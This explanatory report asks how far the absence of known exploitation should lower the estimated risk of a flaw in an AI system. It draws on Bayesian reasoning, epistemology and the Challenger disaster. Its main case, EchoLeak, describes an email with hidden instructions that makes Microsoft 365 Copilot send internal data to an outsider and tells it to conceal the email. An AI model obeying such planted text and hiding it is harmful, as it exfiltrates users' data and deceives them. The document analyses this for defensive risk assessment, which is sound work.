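# No known exploitation: what it says about the risk of a flaw in an AI system

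## The argument and the terms it uses

Security researchers often work out how to attack an AI system, show that the attack works and publish it while nobody knows of a criminal or spy who has done the same. The system's owners then have to decide how dangerous the flaw is, and the absence of known attacks is part of their evidence. The question of how much weight to give that absence comes up throughout computer security, and it has become more pressing as companies give language models access to their email and files.

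EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's AI assistant 365 Copilot, is a well-documented case. The startup Aim Security discovered it in January 2025 and announced it on 11 June. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) outlines the attack. Someone outside a company sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that hides instructions for Copilot. Copilot processes the email along with the rest of the mailbox, follows the instructions and sends internal data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw, after a first attempt in April was incomplete, and then thanked Aim for reporting it "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted".

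Aim's account is inconsistent about whether there were victims. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, wrote that the firm "is not aware of any customers being impacted to date", and further down that Microsoft "has confirmed that no customers were affected". Only the first statement is compatible with there having been a victim. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, are inconsistent in the same way. They write that Microsoft reported no evidence of exploitation, but their timeline has analysts confirming, a day after publication, that no exploitation had occurred.

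Microsoft runs the service and may well have had logs that could show whether anyone had exploited the flaw, but neither Goldman nor Ravia describes what it searched. Victims would have been unlikely to notice an attack, because the attacker's email told Copilot not to mention the email, and Reddy and Gujral note that the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image. Aim and Microsoft also had an interest in how the flaw was reported, since Aim sells protection against such attacks and Microsoft sells Copilot.

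### Terms

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in a system that an attacker could use to make it do what its owner forbids. A demonstration, or proof of concept, is a working attack that researchers build and show without malicious use, as Aim did with EchoLeak. Exploitation is malicious use of a flaw against real targets, or "in the wild".

*Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), explains where the agency draws the line between demonstration and exploitation in practice. CISA counts a failed attempt as exploitation, as well as an attack on a honeypot, a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract intruders. It does not count scanning for weak systems, security research or a proof of concept. CISA adds that publishing a proof of concept can make exploitation more likely, but does not by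 itself mean that anyone has exploited the flaw or will.

"No known exploitation", then, means that nobody has publicly documented exploitation. Some may have occurred all the same.

A CVE is a numbered public entry for one software vulnerability; EchoLeak's is CVE-2025-32711. A KEV list is a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA keeps one, and the security firm VulnCheck keeps another that includes flaws missing from CISA's. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. A flaw that attackers are exploiting can therefore be missing from CISA's catalogue because it has no CVE number or no clear remedy.

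A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows of it or has a fix. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly review of zero-days, counts those exploited before a patch was publicly released, and cautions that its analysis is based on zero-days that somebody detected and disclosed. The term is easy to confuse with "zero-click", which means only that the victim need not do anything. Aim called EchoLeak zero-click, but nobody has shown that it was a zero-day.

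Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text is in a page, email or file that the model reads, as in EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral trace the weakness to the fact that a model can treat anything in its prompt as an instruction, so it may follow a sentence in a stranger's email as if it were a request from the user. Software that handles database queries can check its input against a fixed format, but ordinary language has no such format. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that a lasting fix would require redesigning how AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) handle trusted and untrusted text. Microsoft's repair closed one route through Copilot but did not fix the general problem.

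### Three questions

In this report, risk means the probability of harmful exploitation over a stated period, weighted by the size of the harm. In ordinary talk, "is it risky?" combines three questions: whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether anyone will, and how much harm would follow if they did. The lack of known exploitation is direct evidence about the first question and at most indirect evidence about the other two.

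The public entry for EchoLeak, in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes three fields that CISA filled in on 14 June 2025, three days after the entry appeared: exploitation "none", automatable "yes" and technical impact "total". The values were the same in November 2026. They are consistent, because an attack can be easy to repeat at scale and do severe damage when it succeeds, even if no one has been caught using it.

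CISA's entry of "none" stayed unchanged for more than sixteen months between its decision and the November update, which should lower one's estimate of the chance that somebody used EchoLeak before the fix. But it should lower it by less than the length of time suggests, because Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time the method became public, and nothing was left to exploit from June onwards. The later months could only have brought late reports of thefts from before the fix.

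Whether anyone will exploit EchoLeak in future has a firmer answer, which depends almost entirely on Microsoft's fix rather than on the lack of known exploitation. Copilot is a hosted service, so Microsoft could change it for every customer at once. If the same flaw had been in a program that thousands of companies install and update themselves, many copies would have stayed unrepaired, and attackers could still have exploited them later even if no exploitation was known. Gruss's main worry was that other companies' agents might have similar flaws. Microsoft's fix does not protect those agents, and the lack of known exploitation of Copilot is weak evidence about whether they will be exploited.

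The size of the harm is a separate question. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). The scores differ on whether the damage would reach beyond the flawed component and whether an attacker could alter data as well as steal it. Neither score depends on how many attacks have taken place, so the theft of a company's internal files would be just as severe if it were the first such attack. The lack of incidents does make the estimate of harm rougher, because nobody has actual losses to measure.

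US government practice now separates these questions to some extent. Under the directive CISA (2026) issued in June, federal agencies decide what to repair first by considering whether a flaw is on the KEV list, how exposed the affected system is, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how much technical damage the attack would do.

### The strong form, the weak form and the reply

The argument against treating a lack of known exploitation as reassuring has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, learning that a flaw has no known exploitation should not change one's estimate of the risk. In the weak form, the lack of known exploitation does not show that the risk is low.

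Suppose an analyst estimates a 40 per cent chance that someone will exploit a certain flaw in the next year, then lowers the estimate to 30 per cent after learning that nobody has documented any exploitation so far. (The numbers are invented.) Anyone who holds the strong form has to call that reduction a mistake, while someone who holds only the weak form can accept it and point out that 30 per cent is still a lot.

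Under the strong form, the absence of known exploitation should not change the risk estimate at all, however long it lasts and however closely defenders are watching. A single flaw in a system that had been heavily used and well monitored for years without attacks would disprove this as a general rule. The strong form may still hold for particular flaws, where nobody was looking or attackers never had an opening. Of the three questions, it is close to correct about the size of the harm and least believable about past exploitation. The weak form is much easier to defend but less conclusive, because what counts as "low" depends on the starting estimate and on how bad the outcome would be. A one per cent chance of losing a day's work is low, but few people would say the same of a one per cent chance that a hospital's systems fail.

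People switch between two claims. They assert that the absence of known exploitation tells us nothing about the risk, but when somebody objects, they defend the weaker claim that it does not prove the system is safe.

The opposing argument is that attackers' apparent inaction reflects their judgement that indirect prompt injection isn't worth using, and that they are the people best placed to judge. Criminals and spies look for ways into systems for a living. According to Reddy and Gujral, more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by the middle of 2024, and the mailboxes it searches hold the sort of material that thieves want. An email costs almost nothing to send. Researchers had demonstrated indirect prompt injection in 2023, so the general idea had been public for about two years by the time of EchoLeak. If the attack paid well, somebody would surely have used it often enough for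 cases to surface. Yet Reddy and Gujral could still describe such attacks, up to EchoLeak, as largely theoretical, with no confirmed breach in the real world. Perhaps the attack fails too often outside a laboratory, or a stolen password does the same job with less trouble.

A security team that ignores attackers' behaviour will spend time on flaws that no attacker wants to use, leaving less time to repair flaws that attackers are using.

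The strength of the reply depends on whether attackers had the time and motive to act, and whether anyone would have noticed if they did. It is doubtful that they had enough time to exploit EchoLeak itself. The instructions were published after the fix, so an attacker would have had to find the same chain of weaknesses independently before the fix, and Aim's researchers had spent about three months analyzing Copilot. The reply is much stronger for prompt injection in general, because the idea had been public for years and there were many possible targets. The lack of known attacks can therefore be weak evidence about a single flaw but fairly strong evidence about how much attackers had so far exploited the whole class.

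### Who makes each case about AI

In December 2025, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) drew attention to an essay of the same name by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how an organisation gets away with ignoring its safety rules until ignoring them becomes part of its culture. The familiar example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rehberger sees the same drift among companies that let a language model's output trigger consequential actions even though the model does not follow instructions reliably. Because usually nothing goes wrong, these companies relax their checks or drop human oversight. He writes that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

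This argument adds a claim to the weak form. If Rehberger is right, the bad inference leads people to misjudge the danger and also increases it, because they treat each month without known exploitation as a reason to remove another safeguard. Willison worries that nobody will care about prompt injection until it has caused headline-grabbing economic harm.

In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Patrick Garrity (2026), a researcher at VulnCheck, responded to warnings about flaws that AI tools discover in software of every kind, as distinct from flaws in AI systems themselves. The AI company Anthropic had cautioned in April that such discoveries could help attackers hijack systems or steal data. Garrity compared AI-found flaws with VulnCheck's KEV list, found that attackers had exploited them at about the same low rate as other flaws, and judged the fears "overhyped relative to the evidence available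 today". Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* set his findings against talk of a "vulnpocalypse". Garrity also wrote that evidence of exploitation often surfaces late and that the risk is not imaginary.

At the end of September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reported that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, cited Google in putting the growth in exploitations at almost 100 per cent. This overall rise does not refute Garrity's comparison, since AI-found flaws could still be exploited no more often than others, but it makes the limited exploitation seen in early 2026 a less reliable guide to what comes next.

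Rehberger and Garrity contradict each other less than their tone suggests. Garrity counts attacks on numbered software flaws. Several organisations look for these attacks with decoy machines and other sensors, so a low count is some evidence that the attacks are rare. Rehberger describes companies that conclude their own AI products are secure because they have seen no attacks on them, often when no one has looked very hard.

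Practitioners still rank prompt injection first among the dangers in language-model applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* covers the latest ranking by OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security guidance. OWASP found that practitioners' fears closely match recorded incidents for leaks of sensitive information, but not for prompt injection. A ranking cannot show whether practitioners are overrating the danger of prompt injection or incidents are going unrecorded.

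## When the absence of evidence counts as evidence

A short list of recorded incidents could mean that attacks are rare or that they are well hidden, but it can still favour one explanation over the other. How strongly it does so depends on how likely an attack was to be recorded.

The strong form of the argument is a version of an older slogan, "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". The geologist Thomas Sheppard printed the phrase in 1895 and credited it to another geologist, Dugald Bell, as Brewer recounts in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* (2024). Sheppard was defending the view that an ice sheet had carried foreign boulders to England. A critic had asked why the ice left no moraine, the bank of debris that builds up at a glacier's front. Two years later Bell himself argued from missing evidence, against geologists who believed that the sea had once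 covered the land and that drifting ice had dropped the boulders. He said that so high a sea would have left traces in countless places, and that the few traces on offer probably had another cause. The lack of widespread traces was stronger evidence than the lack of a moraine, because a single moraine might easily be missing even if the ice had been there.

### Bayes' theorem and the symmetry

Call H the hypothesis that someone has exploited a certain flaw, and ¬H the hypothesis that nobody has. Call E the existence of a public report of exploitation, and N the lack of one. Pr(H) is the prior, the probability an analyst gives to H before checking for reports. Pr(H | N), the posterior, is the probability of H once the analyst has found none. Bayes' theorem, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, connects the two:

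Pr(H | N) = Pr(N | H) × Pr(H) / Pr(N)

The same equation holds for ¬H. Dividing the first by the second removes Pr(N) and leaves the odds:

Pr(H | N) / Pr(¬H | N) = [Pr(N | H) / Pr(N | ¬H)] × [Pr(H) / Pr(¬H)]

The first bracket on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times as probable the observation is under one hypothesis as under the other. Finding nothing lowers the odds of exploitation exactly when this ratio is below 1, that is, when Pr(N | H) < Pr(N | ¬H). A report either exists or doesn't, so Pr(N | H) = 1 − Pr(E | H), and likewise for ¬H. The condition is therefore equivalent to Pr(E | H) > Pr(E | ¬H). Finding nothing counts against exploitation whenever a report was more probable with exploitation than without it, even if a report was unlikely in both cases.

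There is also a symmetry, because the prior is a weighted average of the two estimates the analyst might end up with:

Pr(H) = Pr(H | E) × Pr(E) + Pr(H | N) × Pr(N)

If a report of an attack would raise the estimated risk above the prior, the absence of one must lower it, if only slightly, because the prior is a weighted average of the estimates in those two cases. The strong form of the claim, that the absence of reports is no evidence at all, holds for a given flaw only if a confirmed attack would also change nothing or if no report could ever have appeared. Hardly anyone would accept the first condition, and the second is sometimes true, but only where nobody has looked or where looking could not have helped.

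### How large the change is

Suppose the prior probability of exploitation is 20 per cent and there are no false reports. The detection probability, d, is the chance that exploitation, if it happened, would be noticed, traced to the flaw and made public. The likelihood ratio is then 1 − d.

If attackers have exploited 200 of 1,000 such flaws and d is 0.9, reports exist for 180 of the 200. Of the 820 flaws with no known exploitation, attackers have used 20, or 2.4 per cent. If d is 0.5, 900 flaws have no known exploitation, and attackers have used 100 of them, or 11 per cent. If d is 0.1, the figures are 180 of 980, or 18 per cent. The table adds an analyst who started out much more worried.

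| Detection probability (d) | Likelihood ratio (1 − d) | Posterior from a 20% prior | Posterior from an 80% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.4% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 11% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 18% | 78% |
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 80% |

With a prior of 20 per cent, d has to exceed about 0.55 for silence to halve the estimate. Two analysts who agree about d can still disagree about whether the flaw is dangerous if they started from different priors. The value of d has to be measured because reasoning alone cannot settle it.

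False reports make silence a little less informative. For instance, an investigator might blame a break-in on the wrong flaw. If an unexploited flaw has a 10 per cent chance of being falsely reported as exploited, and d is 0.5, the likelihood ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.56 and the posterior from 11 to 12 per cent.

All these figures concern past exploitation. Silence lowers an estimate for the coming year by less. Suppose the chance of exploitation next year is 60 per cent for a flaw that attackers have already used and 10 per cent for one they haven't. (These numbers are invented too.) With a 20 per cent prior for past use, the forecast starts at 20 per cent. If d is 0.5, silence nearly halves the estimate of past use but lowers the forecast only to about 16 per cent. Even if d is 0.9, the forecast is still 11 per cent, because attackers can start using a flaw that nobody has used so far.

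The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009). He starts from the law of likelihood, by which an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much. The law leaves out the prior, so people who disagree about how dangerous a flaw was to begin with can still agree on how much evidence the absence of known exploitation provides. According to Brewer, Sober considers the slogan strictly false but understands why it survives. When evidence was unlikely to turn up anyway, its absence makes so little difference that people can harmlessly call it none. Sober compares such cases to confirming that all ravens are black by looking at things that are neither black nor ravens, such as a white shoe.

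A fall from 20 to 18 per cent is small enough that a busy security team loses little by treating it as no change. The team makes a mistake if it turns this into a rule and applies it to a system where d is 0.9.

### Someone has to have looked

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) uses "absence of evidence" to mean that somebody searched for evidence and failed to find it. In its running example, a man in a snowbound cabin looks outside and sees no bear tracks, so probably no bear has visited. But if he never looks outside, his chance of seeing tracks is about zero whether or not a bear came, so not having seen any is no evidence that no bear came. Likewise, if a drug's makers never checked for side effects, not having found any is no evidence that it has none.

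A company that keeps no record of what its AI assistant reads and sends can truthfully say that it knows of no attack, but that is almost no evidence that none took place. The company might still learn of an attack if a thief boasted or a customer complained, so d is not quite zero, but the strong form is very nearly right in this case.

Stephens then adds a friend who is staying at the cabin and likes to cover up bear tracks. Now the snow will be smooth whether or not a bear came, so checking it no longer helps. In general, tracks are evidence of bears, but an analyst has to use everything known about the case, including the friend's habit.

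Attackers can hide the evidence of an attack. The EchoLeak email, for example, included an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email. Few attackers cover up everything, though, and they differ in skill, so the estimate should treat careful and careless attackers separately. Suppose the 20 per cent prior consists of a 10 per cent chance that a careful attacker has used the flaw without leaving a trace, and a 10 per cent chance that a careless one has used it, whom defenders would catch nine times in ten. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that a careless attacker used the flaw drops from 10 per cent to about 1. The chance that a careful one did rises slightly, from 10 to 11 per cent, because a careful attacker would leave nothing to find. The total still falls, from 20 to 12 per cent. But nearly all of the remaining probability concerns the attackers who are hardest to catch,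 and if they also do the most damage, the expected harm falls by much less than the probability.

The strong form therefore holds only for the narrow hypothesis that an attacker who leaves no trace has used the flaw. Its defenders often seem to have such an attacker in mind, perhaps a foreign intelligence service. But most attackers lack that skill, so it doesn't follow that the absence of known exploitation is uninformative about attackers in general.

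Stephens acknowledges that his argument shows only which way an estimate should change, not by how much, and that other evidence may outweigh it. A lowered estimate can also turn out to be wrong. Scientists believed that the coelacanth had died out in the Cretaceous because the fish was missing from the later fossil record, until somebody caught a live one near South Africa in 1938.

### "I would have heard by now"

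Most people who cite the lack of known exploitation have not looked for it themselves. They assume that somebody else would have found an attack and that they would have heard about it. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls this kind of reasoning relying on coverage. Gerken (2012), in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, quotes his description of someone who rejects a claim because "if p were true one would have heard about it by now".

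Goldberg's *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* (2022) describes a well-read friend who refused to believe that extreme poverty had fallen sharply over two decades. He assumed he would have heard about it, but the decline had received little news coverage. The same reasoning does work for the Eiffel Tower, since anyone who hasn't heard that it collapsed can assume it is still standing.

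*The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists Goldberg's five conditions for a belief based on the absence of evidence to be reliable: source existence, reliable coverage, a sufficient interval, silence and receptivity. Such beliefs about attacks on AI systems meet some of these conditions much better than others.

*Source existence* means that someone regularly reports on the matter. CISA and VulnCheck do this for software flaws with CVE numbers. But suppose a stranger persuades a retailer's AI customer-service agent to reveal other people's orders. The flaw may have no CVE number, in which case CISA's catalogue would not include it. The public would then depend on the retailer, the model's supplier or a journalist to report the incident.

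*Reliable coverage* requires that the source would find and report most cases. In his newspaper article, Goldberg says this takes facts that are easy to observe and competent reporters who manage to publish them. AI attacks meet this condition least well. A victim of EchoLeak, for example, would have had almost nothing to notice or report.

Enough time must also have passed for the source to discover the facts and report them (the *sufficient interval*). How much time is enough depends on how long exploitation usually takes to come to light. EchoLeak meets this condition reasonably well because it has been public for well over a year, but a flaw that researchers announced last week does not.

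The *silence* condition requires only that no report of exploitation has appeared. It is easy to get wrong because people treat a lack of reports about one flaw as a lack of reports about its whole class. Nobody has reported exploitation of EchoLeak, but Infosecurity Magazine wrote of limited incidents of prompt injection, the class EchoLeak belongs to.

Finally, *receptivity* requires that any report would have reached the person doing the reasoning. A manager who consults only CISA's list will miss flaws that appear only on VulnCheck's. Goldberg's friend made a similar mistake when he assumed his usual newspapers covered more than they did.

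A diligent reader can satisfy all five conditions fairly well for a flaw in widely installed software, but the first two are doubtful for attacks on AI agents. If a source could not have detected an attack, waiting longer or reading more will not make up for that.

Coverage is also better for some events than others. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, points out that nobody could dismiss a small revision to an estimate of global warming, or a new date for a Bronze Age eruption, because the news hadn't mentioned it. Such changes are too minor or obscure to make the news. Similarly, a lack of reports is decent evidence that no AI attack has shut down a national hospital network, but poor evidence that none has copied a small law firm's files.

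Levy adds that the reliability of such a belief depends on whether the sources really would have reported the event, whatever the believer thinks of them. A security chief with excellent monitoring and one with hardly any can feel equally sure that they would have heard. This matters because people use coverage to dismiss surprising claims with minimal debate, as Hundleby (2021) describes in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*. A manager who tells a researcher "we'd know if that were happening" is doing this, and whether the manager is entitled to depends on whether the logs would show it.

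Pedersen and Kallestrup describe a source so good that, for a high proportion of claims in its field, a person who relies on it has evidence for a claim if and only if the claim is true. Suppose this holds for the claim that someone exploited a flaw, and for its denial. If the person has no evidence for the claim, it is false and its denial is true, so the person must have evidence for the denial. With such a source, lacking enough evidence to justify believing there was an attack is enough to justify believing there was none.

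That conclusion is much stronger than a slightly lower estimate, and it requires a d close to 1. A bank that records every transaction and reconciles its accounts daily may get near that level for theft of money. Public reporting on AI attacks does not, because companies rarely announce that they looked for an intruder and found none. An outsider therefore usually can't tell whether a company searched and found nothing or never searched.

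### Sciences that argue from absence anyway

On the probabilistic account, absent evidence carries weight only where there was good reason to expect evidence. Brewer objects that this leaves out a way scientists reason, since geologists argue from missing rocks about periods so remote that most traces would have vanished anyway. His example is the dispute over when plate tectonics began. Certain rocks, such as blueschist, seem to form only where one plate slides under another, and they appear in the record only from the Neoproterozoic era onward, which began about a billion years ago. The geologist Robert Stern infers that the present episode of plate tectonics began in that era. Others reply that older blueschist eroded away, or that a hotter Earth recycled its crust faster and destroyed it.

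Brewer defends Stern on practical grounds. Treating the absence as real makes researchers spell out and test the assumptions that link rocks to plates. They would have no reason to start that work if they dismissed the absence as proving nothing.

The example fits the probabilistic account better than Brewer allows, because Stern spends much of his effort trying to show that d was high by arguing that the rocks would have survived. He points out that erosion affects each kind of rock differently, so if it had wiped out the record, the surviving amounts of the different rocks should not rise and fall together, but they do. He also argues that if evidence survives from before and after a quiet period, it should survive from the period itself.

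Security teams could use both. Suppose sensors caught attacks in March and again in September, with no change to the sensors in between. The lack of detections over the summer is then stronger evidence that there were no attacks than it would be if the sensors had never caught anything. Intruders might also wipe logs, but that wouldn't stop stolen data from turning up for sale or customers from complaining. If there are no signs of an attack in the logs, no stolen data for sale and no complaints, tampering becomes a less likely explanation for the clean logs. Stern's critics would object that some unknown event may have destroyed the evidence from the quiet period only, just as a new hiding technique in July would make the sensors miss attacks that summer.

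Brewer's advice to act as if the hypothesis were true doesn't carry over here. A geologist who provisionally assumes that there were no plates loses some time if the assumption is wrong, but a company that gives its AI agent wider access because it provisionally assumes there are no attackers may lose its customers' data. His argument is a good reason to find out why no attacks have come to light, but not to lower the estimate before anyone has found out.

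### Warnings that no quiet period could weaken

People who warn about a flaw also have to take the evidence into account. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made the main criticism of how they argue. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) points out that a break-in proves a system was insecure, but no observation can prove a system is secure, because an attack may still come. So a prediction of attack that gives no date can never be proved false, though it can come true. Herley reports that he used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but even that doesn't disprove the claim that someone will eventually guess it.

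Herley argues that to refute the claim that a precaution is necessary for security, someone would have to produce a system that is secure without it, and nobody can show that any system is secure. New information can therefore add to the list of necessary precautions but never remove one, and nobody can rank them by importance. In IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness* (2017), he said that the field had been wrong about passwords for decades because it had cut itself off from feedback.

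A quiet year is just as likely if an undated warning is true as if it is false. As long as the person giving the warning refuses to say how soon, the likelihood ratio stays at 1 and the estimate doesn't change. The strong form is then correct, but only because the warning predicts nothing that a quiet year could count against. Such a warning also gives no reason to repair the flaw this month rather than in ten years, and it could be made about any flaw.

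People often avoid this problem by claiming only that a bad outcome can happen, not that it will. Herley regards such claims as empty, since they are true of everything that nobody has made impossible. That seems too harsh on demonstrations. When Aim Security's researchers built a working attack on Copilot, they proved that a particular route into the product worked, and a later period without known attacks cannot undo that finding. But they did not prove that criminals would take the same route, and an estimate of risk has to consider both whether an attack works and whether criminals would use it.

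Herley's argument also has limits, and he points out some of them himself. Passengers on a ship without lifeboats have the same voyage as everyone else unless the ship sinks, so an uneventful crossing is little evidence of whether lifeboats are worth having. Attackers may leave a flaw alone because they have an easier way in, and may return to it once that way closes. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, it would take millions of users and several years to show that a precaution makes any difference. Someone who stands by a warning after one quiet year therefore isn't necessarily being dogmatic. Herley asks whether an observation could refute a claim outright, but a risk estimate can fall a long way without reaching zero, so a quiet year counts as evidence if it lowers the estimate.

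Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a claim should make an observable difference. He rejects "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" as a condition because one can always say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough. A deadline helps, but it isn't enough for AI attacks. Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens, and the victim of a silent data theft may not. A testable warning therefore has to state the systems at risk, the kind of attack, the deadline, who would notice the attack and where the report would appear. It also has to give the probability of such a report if the warning is right and the probability if it is wrong.

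Suppose an analyst sees a 50 per cent chance that criminals will find a new type of AI assistant worth attacking. If they do, she expects a 60 per cent chance that at least one company will publicly confirm a theft through the assistant within twelve months. If they don't, she puts the chance of such a report at 5 per cent, to allow for a stray attack or a mistaken report. A confirmed theft would then raise her estimate from 50 to 92 per cent, and a year without one would lower it to 30. She might still want the flaw repaired at 30 per cent. But she has said in advance how much a year without a report would lower her estimate, and a colleague who thinks 60 per cent is too high can dispute that number.

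People who call a flaw harmless should also say what evidence would prove them wrong. A single attack would refute their claim, but if they keep no logs that would show an attack, the claim is as hard to refute as the vaguest warning.

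## What a record of zero incidents can rule out

If a company keeps good logs, searches them properly and finds no attack on its AI system, it can calculate how high the true rate of attacks could be before finding none would be surprising. The method comes from medicine, where doctors often have to judge the risk of a complication that none of their patients has had.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of an incident in one trial, where a trial might be one operation, one flight or one month of use, and let n be the number of trials. If the trials are independent and p is the same in each, the chance of getting through one trial safely is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through all n is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

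(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand recommended this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, repeated the advice for surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths. None of the published series in that article included a blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bound on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series.

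The bound is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower. The bound does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below it, because that claim would need a prior.

### Estimates that start from a prior

In the eighteenth century, Laplace worked out a single best estimate of p, the chance of an incident in one trial, by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. After n trials without an incident, his estimate is 1/(n + 2). This is the average of all values of p, each weighted by how probable a clean record would be if that value were true. The table compares Laplace's estimate with that of an analyst who expects 1 incident in 50 trials and gives that expectation as much weight as data from 50 trials. The analyst's estimate is 1/(n + 50).

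| Trials without an incident | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three | Laplace's estimate | Estimate starting from 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| 24 | 11.7% | 12.5% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

After ten trials, Laplace's estimate is five times the other analyst's, but the two nearly agree after a thousand. Laplace's assumption is also strange for rare events, because it puts the chance of an incident at one in two before any trials. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that switching to another supposedly neutral prior doesn't help. After ten trials without an incident, the priors that statisticians use to express ignorance give 95 per cent limits from almost zero to 24 per cent.

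Another approach is to use what is already known. In one example, an older dye for medical scans causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients to receive a new dye has reacted. By the rule of three, the new dye's rate could be as high as 1.8 per cent, twelve times the old dye's. If doctors expected the new dye to be about as safe as the old one, and were 95 per cent sure it was no more than five times as dangerous, their upper limit after the same 167 patients would be 0.11 per cent.

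Using the upper bound to be cautious can backfire. Winkler and colleagues describe the newborn daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8 per cent if the test's false-positive rate was set by the rule of three, but 5.3 per cent with their best estimate of that rate. A security team would make the same mistake if it dismissed a monitor's first alert because it had assumed the worst about the false-alarm rate. Multiplying several 95 per cent upper bounds, one for each step of an attack, also gives a result more pessimistic than a 95 per cent bound, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out.

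### Twenty-four shuttle flights

NASA flew the space shuttle 24 times without losing one before Challenger broke apart in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Those 24 flights were compatible with a loss rate of nearly 12 per cent.

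The flights did almost nothing to settle the disagreement. A run of 24 safe flights was almost certain if the managers were right, but it still had a 79 per cent chance if the engineers were right, so the likelihood ratio in the managers' favour was only about 1.3. To bring the upper bound down to 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights, which would take more than 800 years at one a day.

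NASA's safety office later concluded that even the engineers had been too optimistic. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a Florida Today report that the office put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, including Challenger's last. At those odds, the fleet had about a 7 per cent chance of completing 24 flights safely, so NASA had been lucky, but not extraordinarily lucky.

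Managers had better evidence than the run of safe flights. Feynman cited a count of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 of which had failed, and thought special care might bring the failure rate to a little below 1 in 100. Each shuttle had two booster rockets, so 1 in 100 per booster means about 1 in 50 per flight. The last column of the table starts from that figure, and 24 safe flights lower it only to 1 in 74.

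The flights had also produced warnings that a count of losses leaves out. On several missions, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints. On one flight the erosion went a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

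He found that NASA had also changed what it counted as a failure. Aviation regulators count a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition no shuttle engine had ever failed. A company does something similar if it counts only confirmed data thefts and ignores cases where its AI agent obeyed a hidden instruction but another control happened to stop the data from leaving.

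Feynman compared relying on past flights to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next". The comparison slightly understates the evidence from a safe flight, because a player who knows how many bullets are in the gun learns nothing about the odds by surviving. NASA did not know its loss rate, so each safe flight was some evidence for a lower one, though Feynman was right that it was very little.

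The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, rejects the comparison for a different reason. She went through NASA's archives expecting to find managers who knowingly gambled. Instead she found that, flight after flight, managers and engineers noticed damage, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and then agreed that it was an acceptable risk. When the next mission returned safely, the decision became a precedent for flying with the same damage again. In *System Effects*, Vaughan adds that engineers believed they had fixed the problem when a flight came back with less damage, and came to see recurring damage as normal. She finds the same pattern in the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after years of foam breaking off the fuel tank.

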